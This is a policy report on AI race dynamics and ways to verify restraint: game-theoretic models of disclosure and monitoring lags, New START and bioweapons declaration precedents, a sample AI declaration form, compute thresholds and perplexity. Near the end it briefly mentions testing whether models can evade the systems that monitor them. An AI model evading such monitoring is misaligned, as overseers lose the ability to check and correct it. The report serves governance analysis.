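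In the model, the race also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing an unsafe system before the winner has finished. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer, whatever the states know about each other. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

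### Laggards who can still win

Disclosure can be unsafe even when it reveals a large gap, according to a model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In the model, each of two states can see how much the other knows about a new technology. Each can wait to learn more, use a basic version now, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that uses a version well within its knowledge is much less likely to cause a disaster than one working at the limit of its knowledge.

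In one example, a state runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster if it uses AI at the limit of its knowledge, and a 1 per cent risk if it uses AI one level below that limit. A laggard that has mastered only the basic version must take the 11 per cent risk to use it. If the laggard catches up, it can use equally powerful AI at a 1 per cent risk, so a close race can be safer than an unequal one.

This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's basic version has a good chance of winning. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have a real chance, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up. So before telling a rival that it is behind, a government needs to judge whether the rival would give up or gamble.

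States might also share safety research to reassure each other, but this can backfire too. In an example with low enmity (0.3), both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, neither uses the technology while one of them is ahead. A modest safety improvement could therefore lead states to use a technology they had avoided out of fear. Larger improvements eventually reduce the overall risk.

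Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

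Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to play more safely when ahead and less safely when behind. These patterns are suggestive at best, because the researchers found them after the fact and both of their preregistered predictions failed. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one of their two fullest models and not significant in the other. Every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding them would have helped.

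### Seeing a defection in time

None of this work includes an agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies when two competing companies can keep each other to a safe pace. Each company chooses a speed of development from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe, advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced company's deployed AI goes beyond the threshold, both companies face a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

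The companies are *pacing* if they both advance at speed g and so stay exactly on the threshold. Each would like to get ahead, because its profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Each discounts future profits at rate r.

The two companies start level, and each sees the other's progress only after a monitoring lag, L, when the other deploys its new model. A company that secretly switches to full speed therefore builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out and starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 compares two values, both measured in multiples of the company's initial profit. The value of pacing forever is

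P(0) = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

The value of cheating, B(L), is the profit from racing while the rival is still pacing, plus the profit after the rival notices and joins in, allowing for the chance that a disaster ends everything. Pacing can last only if the lag L is at most L\*, where B(L\*) = P(0).

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3. Let the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike beyond the threshold, be 0.15, or about a 14 per cent chance in one unit of time. Then

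P(0) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5

B(L) = 10(1 − e^(−0.1L)) + 4e^(−0.1L) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1L)

The term with the 10 is profit before the rival notices, and the term with the 4 is profit afterwards. With a lag of one unit, cheating is worth about 4.6 and doesn't pay. With a lag of three, it is worth about 5.6 and does. The two values are equal when e^(−0.1L) = 5/6, which makes L\* about 1.8. If a unit of time were a year, each company would have to find out within about 22 months. These inputs are invented, so the 22 months is no guide to a real agreement, but the way the answer changes with the hazard is instructive:

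| Hazard beyond the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None; pacing fails even with instant monitoring |
| 0.12 | About 0.7 |
| 0.15 | About 1.8 |
| 0.20 | About 4.6 |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

If the companies rate the danger of AI below 0.1, which is (1 − g)(α − β), each would rather race even if its rival saw everything at once and raced back, so no amount of transparency can sustain pacing. At 0.25 and above, which is (1 − g)α, fear of disaster is enough to sustain pacing without monitoring. Between these values, pacing depends on monitoring, which has to be faster the less dangerous the companies think AI is.

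Short lags make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, because a company that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. The companies still need a way to agree to slow down together.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. The time that matters runs from the start of cheating to the rival's response, so the evaluator would have to report quickly, and the rival would have to believe the report and be ready to act on it.

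The model probably makes long lags look safer than they are. In the model, a hidden lead grows steadily and brings neither profit nor danger until the company deploys its new AI system. A real company could use an unreleased system to speed up its research, so its lead might grow faster the longer it stayed hidden. The unreleased system could also cause harm inside the company.

### One disclosure, two effects

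Emery-Xu's model is about disclosure as reassurance. States learn how capable they both are and then choose how careful to be, with no agreement to keep. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about seeing a defection early. The companies already know that they started from equal positions, and openness helps by reducing the reward for cheating. The same access to a laboratory could serve both to reassure and to catch a defection early.

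Suppose two states let evaluators into each other's laboratories every month, and the evaluators find that the states are almost level in a highly decisive race. Without a limit on development, this news could lead both to cut corners. If both have agreed to a limit, the visits also give them a reason to keep to it, because neither can get far ahead unseen. It would make sense for such states to agree on the limit before revealing exactly how close they are.

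States may also be able to separate information about the pace of AI development from information about capability. To help others notice cheating sooner, a monitor has to report whether a state has sped up, but it might not need to reveal how good that state's best model is. A one-off disclosure can correct a mistaken estimate of a rival's capability today, but it won't help anyone notice cheating sooner next year.

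Faster monitoring can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies companies that can stop developing but can never restart. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped, and each suspects that the other may be a reckless type that will never stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster strikes, but if it is high, two sensible companies will almost certainly not race forever.

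At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible outcomes. In that range, faster detection means each company loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first, and if both wait, the race continues. Once detection becomes fast enough, stopping early works again. In principle, replacing yearly reports with monthly ones could do harm that daily monitoring would undo. The problem arises because stopping is permanent, so states could reduce it by agreeing to pause on the same date and keeping the right to resume if the other side doesn't pause.

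### Companies, states and unequal rivals

Fudenberg and Koh think their results on pacing might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model is of companies, which care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A government that also cared about the people killed would find restraint more attractive. But it might also value being ahead much more than a company does, because it wants military power as well as revenue.

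Small changes in these values can change L\* a lot. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, raising the return on a player's own capability from 0.5 to 0.55 cuts L\* from about 1.8 to 1.0. Raising the harm done by a rival's progress from 0.3 to 0.45 increases L\* to about 2.5, because a race in which both sides advance is then worth less to each. So a state that mainly fears its rival's progress may be easier to hold to an agreement than one that mainly wants to dominate.

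The calculation also requires both sides to know these values and to agree on the danger. Suppose one government puts the hazard at 0.15 and the other at 0.08. The second would race even under perfect monitoring, and the first might not realise this until the race had begun. Shared evidence about how dangerous the technology is could then help more than another list of chips. Such lists also can't show whether a rival is the reckless type, because that depends on its intentions.

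Real rivals, including the United States and China, are also unlikely to start at the same level. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with a gap between rivals and no monitoring lag, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may be willing to wait, but not if safety research is too far behind. An agreement between unequal states would therefore have to settle whether the follower may catch up, and monitors would need to distinguish permitted development from cheating.

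The states in Emery-Xu's model can differ in capability, but they have the same level of enmity and know how decisive the race is. If only one government thinks a small lead would be decisive, disclosure could calm one and alarm the other. None of these models includes the harm a rival could do with the secrets it learns, which is the central problem in Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's model of arms control.

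### What players did with hidden information

Simulation games include some things the equations leave out, such as spying, bargaining and war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform society.

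Players often hid their research and lied about it. Some signed agreements not to advance AI without completing the necessary safety work, then secretly broke them. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Even when all research was public, the companies almost always began racing to advance as fast as possible.

In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The organisers then asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. The more effort the players had put into verification, the harder the organisers made cheating.

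These games are weak evidence about how often real governments would behave this way. The study draws on the recollections of three people who designed the game, ran it and helped to write the paper. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, including those who played Chinese leaders. Asking players in secret whether they want to cheat may also encourage them to do it.

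The games are more useful for showing what a formal model might have missed. In quite a few of them, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. It had sometimes learned of the leader's progress through spying or published research. In the models, a state that discovers it is losing can only give up, cut corners or race, but a real one could sabotage data centres or start a war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a prior agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy was often necessary for a good outcome. A government should therefore consider what it can promise its rival before revealing a commanding lead.

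## Writing the declarations and notifications

A government that discloses information about its AI work must decide what to list, in what units and how often. The best-tested model is the data that the United States and Russia have exchanged about their long-range nuclear weapons. The exchange began in earnest with the 1991 START treaty and continued under New START, signed in 2010.

### How the nuclear exchange worked

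The United States and Russia first had to agree on what to count. New START allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists two other limits, which were 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Some counting rules were crude. Both governments knew that the declared total of warheads could be well below the real one, because a bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry many more.

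A declaration means little unless the parties have agreed on its categories. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited warheads without defining them. Each side declared the number of warheads it chose to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

Within 45 days of New START entering into force in February 2011, the United States and Russia gave each other databases listing their missiles, launchers and bombers by number, type and location. They updated these every six months. Treaties of this kind often require a state to keep its weapons at specified places. A satellite photograph of one missile at an undeclared base then reveals a probable violation, even if nobody has counted the whole force.

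Between updates, the two sides sent notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that have exchanged messages in standard formats since 1988. If Russia moved a missile from one declared base to another, it reported the move, usually within five days, and the Americans corrected their copy of the database. According to buzb.uz's *New START expires*, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in ten years, or about seven a day.

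Each missile and bomber also carried a *unique identifier*, a permanent serial number that appeared in the database and in later notifications. START had used these numbers only for mobile missiles, which are the easiest to count twice. With a number on every missile, an inspector could tell whether a particular missile was the one listed in the database.

*Telemetry* is the stream of measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The other side can use it to estimate how much the missile can carry. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the two sides promised not to hide telemetry needed to check compliance, but each could decide for itself which measurements were needed. START removed most of that discretion by banning encryption and requiring both sides to hand over their recordings, with the information needed to interpret them. New START reduced the requirement to data from up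 to five test flights a year.

Finally, inspectors checked a sample of the declared data. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. START had allowed more kinds of visit, including baseline inspections, visits to closed bases and suspect sites, and a permanent watch outside factories that assembled mobile missiles.

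### What the data were for

Much of this served to verify compliance, but the exchange also reassured both sides. Woolf writes that START's provisions were designed to build each side's confidence that the other was keeping to the limits, and that their detail also improved each country's general understanding of the other's forces. Senator Jon Kyl, who later voted against New START, warned in 2009 that both countries would lose a significant source of information when START expired. His warning is better evidence than praise from the treaty's supporters, though nobody can know how each side would have judged the other without the data.

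Some of New START's provisions make little sense as checks on its limits. The two sides exchanged telemetry, although inspectors did not need it because the treaty did not restrict how much a missile could carry. They also monitored missiles in storage, although the treaty did not limit their number. The main limits did not take effect until February 2018, so for the first seven years the database showed the size of each side's forces and whether they were growing or shrinking. Russia's first declaration listed 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit it had until 2018 to meet.

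### What stopped in 2023, and what remains

Inspections failed first. The two sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia promised to stay within the main limits but stopped carrying out the verification provisions and stopped attending the commission that handled disputes. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

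The United States became much less certain how many warheads Russia had deployed. In September 2022 the State Department could report that Russia had declared 1,549, one below the limit. In a later assessment, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes, the United States could say only that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a "small number" during parts of 2024. Satellites still showed the missiles, but not how many warheads were inside them.

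New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, denied in RFE/RL's *New START* that there was even an informal agreement to observe the old limits. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking.

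Each side still has its satellites and its old records. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep announcing launches of long-range missiles under a 1988 agreement that did not depend on New START. This is a good argument for putting AI notifications in a separate agreement, so that they can continue if a limit collapses. Woolf noted that the START data would stay useful as long as the same weapons remained in service, which for missiles can be decades. Developers replace AI chips within a few years, so an AI database would lose its value much faster.

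### An AI declaration, field by field

Two states could use the same combination for AI, with declarations every six months and notifications of particular events in between. The entries below are invented and describe one site and one training run.

| Field | Sample entry | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by type and site | Site 7: 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision | "They have twice as many chips as we do." |
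| Power capacity | Site 7: 150 megawatts now, 200 by December 2027 | "They are about to expand tenfold." |
| Planned runs above the threshold | One in the next six months | "They are training several giant models at once." |
| Start and end dates | March 1 to May 30, 2027 | "They will finish any day now." |
| Total FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 expected; actual figure to follow | "Their next model is ten times the size of ours." |
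| Evaluation results | Scores on 12 agreed tests, with the computation used per question | "Their best model can already do our researchers' jobs." |
| Gap between internal and released models | Best internal model finished in January; released model is six months older | "They are hiding something years ahead of what they sell." |

Governments could disagree about what counts as an AI chip as easily as about what counts as a warhead. A chip count doesn't measure computing power unless the declaration also gives the chips' speed, which depends on the number format. Many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a state could double or halve its declared computing power by switching formats. The declaration form should require every state to use the same format. It should also include chips in storage, as New START did with missiles.

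The power figure helps to check the chip figure. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. A site with 150 megawatts has little room for more chips, while the owner of a site with 300 would need to explain the spare capacity. New power connections take a long time to build, so the power figure also helps in judging how fast a rival can grow.

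Training runs need notifications because half-yearly declarations are too slow. A 90-day run could start and finish between two exchanges without appearing in either. One notice could go out 30 days before the start and another, with the actual total, within five days of the end. The first reveals a developer's schedule, so companies will probably resist it more.

Evaluation results are easy to misread unless both sides test in the same way. A model can give better answers by using more computation on each question. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, a hundredfold increase in computation raised the score on a difficult school mathematics contest from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. A score reported without the amount of computation used could therefore make a model look much weaker or stronger than it is.

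The last field addresses the monitoring lag, and a truthful entry could easily alarm a rival. In December 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A rival that had assumed the released model was the company's best would have had good reason to worry more.

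### Working out one entry

The total in the sample entry comes from multiplying four other numbers:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it actually achieves, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

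A rival can check the declared total by repeating this calculation. Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to see from outside. At 30 per cent the total would be 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50 per cent 3.9 × 10^26, so a declared total of 3 × 10^26 is plausible for this site and these dates. A total of 3 × 10^25 would be plausible only if most of the chips were doing other work, which should be listed in the declaration.

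### Existing and proposed reporting rules

Several laws and proposals already set thresholds in total FLOP. The last column shows how long the sample site would take to reach each one if all its chips worked on one run.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty, reporting | 10^22 | Report to an international agency before the run starts | 4 minutes |
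| MIRI draft treaty, ban | 10^24 | Prohibited | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer notifies the European Commission | 3 days |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and incident reporting duties for developers | 29 days |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 | Developer reported to the Commerce Department | 29 days |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends.

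In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order came closest to the form above. Developers had to report large training runs, and owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. The sample site would just have reached that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies agreed to develop safety standards, is voluntary.

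SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The RAISE Act, a similar state law, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to publish their chip counts or the FLOP total of a run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with much lower thresholds. Under Article IV, states could freely allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report each run in advance, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline. Larger runs would be illegal, as would more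 than 10^23 FLOP of *post-training*, further training after a model's main run. The sample run is about 300 times the limit.

All these reports go to a regulator or an agency, not to a rival. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, and the EU AI Act does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes, the ones a rival may fear most. MIRI's agency would keep reports confidential unless it found a violation. A rival government would therefore learn that no violation had been found, but not how far ahead or behind the other side was. That may be enough for verification, but it does little to correct an exaggerated estimate of the other side's progress. Domestic reports are still useful, because a government needs a way to collect the figures before it can declare them to anyone else.

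### How the fields go out of date

A FLOP total is a good guide to capability only while the computation needed to reach a given level stays about the same, and that amount is changing quickly. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss some strong models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

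*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on tracking compute, because sites too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could still have used more than 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still catch the biggest models, but it would have missed some important ones.

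Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes the sample site 90 days to train in 2027 would take 30 days in 2028 and ten in 2029. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of models with the capabilities it was meant to catch. The chip declaration would also become misleading, since the same 100,000 chips could do nine times as much after two years. A form therefore needs a date on which the parties review its thresholds. MIRI's draft goes further and lets the agency's technical staff change them.

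Developers have also shifted computation away from the main training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that models improve through ever larger *pretraining*, the main run on text and other data. Developers were already turning to *inference*, the computation a finished model does when someone uses it. They have also expanded *reinforcement learning*, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A state could truthfully declare a modest pretraining run and then use ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning. The FLOP entry should therefore cover all training, with separate lines for pretraining and post-training. Another line should give the share of chips used for inference, or a rival may assume that every chip is training a new model.

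### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Perplexity is the closest AI equivalent to missile telemetry because developers record it during training and it indicates how capable the finished model will be.

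To measure it, a developer gives a model text that it has not seen before. At each point the model assigns a probability, p, to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 gives about 2.1.

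overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these numbers shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

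Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal so far provides a unit for measuring the limits, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

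Anthropic replied on December 4. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the evidence, which uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores:

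| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Jared Kaplan thinks that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but that a high loss doesn't show it is weak. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time waiting at a limit to find better ways to train.

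Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence about how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into everything other than perplexity.

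Each company also measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so OpenAI's 0.76 can't be compared with a figure from Anthropic or DeepSeek, though the shapes of the curves can be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers the measure useful, because what matters most at first is how each company's figure changes from one model to the next. But those changes can be misleading. The same post shows that OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a rival who watched only this number would have thought the company was making no progress.

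Jared Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are not in the sample form but would be valuable additions, since a rival's fears about pace increasingly concern AI that improves AI. The form should also list perplexity on a separate line next to the capability score. On such a form, o3 would have matched GPT-4o on perplexity but scored 22 points higher on capability, which would have pointed a rival to reinforcement learning as the likely source of the gain.

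## Making a declaration believable

Suppose two states fill in the same declaration form. One lists every data centre it has, and the other leaves out a secret one. A rival can't tell from the forms which state is honest. A declaration changes a rival's estimate of whether a state is honest only to the extent that a cheat is less likely than an honest state to file it.

### What a clean form is worth

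*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little a bare declaration can do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret AI programme. All honest states file a clean declaration, meaning one that shows no such programme, and so do 95 per cent of cheats. After a clean declaration, the chance of a secret programme is

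(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985 ≈ 29%

Among 1,000 such states, 300 would be cheats. All 700 honest states and 285 of the cheats would file clean forms, so 285 of the 985 clean forms would be false.

An independent second check that exposes 60 per cent of cheats and never accuses an honest state would catch 171 of the 285. That leaves 114 cheats among the 814 states that pass both tests, so the chance that such a state has a secret programme falls to 14 per cent.

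| Starting estimate | Evidence, all of it clean | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Declaration alone | 29% |
| 30% | Declaration and one check | 14% |
| 30% | Declaration and two independent checks | 6% |
| 30% | Declaration and two checks with the same blind spots | 14% |
| 80% | Declaration and one check | 60% |

A very suspicious government will still think cheating more likely than not after one good check finds nothing. The rival also has to trust the check. If it thinks the check exposes only 10 per cent of cheats, a clean result lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating to 27 per cent.

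Real checks also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest states, 35 of the 206 flagged states would be honest. Governments therefore need a way to investigate a flag before they act on it.

### Forty years of unchecked forms

The members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged declarations for decades with no system for checking them. In 1986 they agreed to report each year on relevant laboratories and activities, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of reports on the convention's meetings, lists 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2024 figure was a record, but about 40 per cent of the convention's 189 members still filed nothing, so a state that is cheating doesn't stand out if it files nothing too.

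The returns that do arrive are hard to use. According to CBW Events, there is broad agreement that they contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. States might submit fewer returns if asked for more detail, but returns with even less detail might be worthless. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, add that there are doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, that few people analyse them, and that many are not public. Preparing returns does have some value at home, because a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing before it can report on them.

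The Soviet Union submitted declarations that omitted the enormous biological weapons programme it was running at the time. In September 1992 Russia agreed to clarify its declaration about past work, but it never gave a full account of the Soviet programme or of the activities it had inherited. Western governments had learned much more about the programme from a defector than from any declaration.

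### Visits that made things worse

The defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a secret weapons laboratory in Leningrad, who fled to Britain in late 1989. Britain and the United States confronted President Gorbachev with what they had learned, and in 1990 he invited them to send a joint team to Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that Pasechnik had worked for. The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms of the visit, which gave the Soviets time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

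The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. Technical staff at Koltsovo admitted doing smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that specialised milling machines were for grinding salt.

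That December a Soviet team visited four American sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas it found decaying storage bunkers and derelict equipment for filling weapons, left over from the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviet side claimed that the United States was keeping this capability in reserve.

The United States, Britain and Russia tried to strengthen the arrangements for the visits with a joint statement in September 1992, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. It allowed visits to non-military sites, in practice with about a day's notice. In November a Russian commission examined the Leningrad institute in St Petersburg. American and British observers ended up asking the questions, and were dismayed when the commission found nothing wrong. In 1993 and 1994 American and British teams visited three new Russian sites and returned to Obolensk. Two of the new sites shared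 their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the parties argued about where each site ended. Russia never let the visitors into its military biological sites, and the process collapsed.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why access can increase suspicion. Suppose an honest host would refuse to open a particular room 10 per cent of the time, to protect commercial or military secrets, and a cheating host would refuse 50 per cent of the time. If inspectors start with a 30 per cent estimate that the host is cheating, one refusal raises it to 68 per cent. The Western teams were refused access several times and also heard some poor explanations.

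Their suspicion was well founded, so the visits worked fairly well as a test of Soviet honesty. The Soviet visit to Pine Bluff is the more worrying precedent for an honest state. The Americans had given up their weapons, but the remains of an old programme can look much like preparations for a new one. A state that opens its AI data centres should expect a similar problem. An empty hall with a large power supply might be a cancelled project or a place to put 50,000 undeclared chips, so the host would do well to explain it, with documents, before the visitors arrive.

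### Making lies harder to sustain

A false declaration is harder to maintain when it contains more related facts. A state that hides 20,000 chips at a declared site also has to understate the site's power use, its purchases and the size of its training runs, and keep these figures consistent from year to year. If each comparison between figures exposed 20 per cent of cheats, and the comparisons were independent, five would expose 67 per cent and ten would expose 89 per cent. The comparisons are rarely independent, because a careful cheat can prepare a single, consistent set of false books. Some of the facts therefore have to come from sources the state does not control.

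National technical means, such as spy satellites, let the states that have them check a declaration, and START made them more useful by requiring each side to say where its missiles were. The Open Skies Treaty, which revived a 1955 proposal by Eisenhower and has been in force since 2002, gave a similar check to countries without spy satellites. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over any part of one another's territory at about three days' notice, with officials from the host country on board. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights.

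American satellites took sharper pictures than the Open Skies aircraft, but both sides knew how the crew had taken the Open Skies pictures. The host could therefore hardly dismiss them as forgeries, and governments could show them to allies without exposing a secret source. President Eisenhower could not do that with his U-2 photographs during the missile gap scare. But the three days' notice before an Open Skies flight gave the host time to move a truck under a roof, where the cameras could not see it. The United States also complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. It left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021, though most of the other members remain.

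Penalties can also help if they deter a larger share of cheats than of honest states from filing a clean declaration. Suppose the risk of punishment leads half of all cheats, but no honest states, to confess or refuse to file. A clean declaration then lowers the estimated chance that a state is cheating from 30 per cent to 18, even without a separate check. But cheats will fear the penalty only if they think they might be caught.

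A company is much easier to punish for a false statement than a state is. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a document called an S-1, and investors can sue over serious falsehoods in it. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold. A rival government has more reason to believe such a filing than a press release. It has less reason to trust that the filing is complete about secret work for the company's own government, which could protect the company from being sued or prosecuted for omissions.

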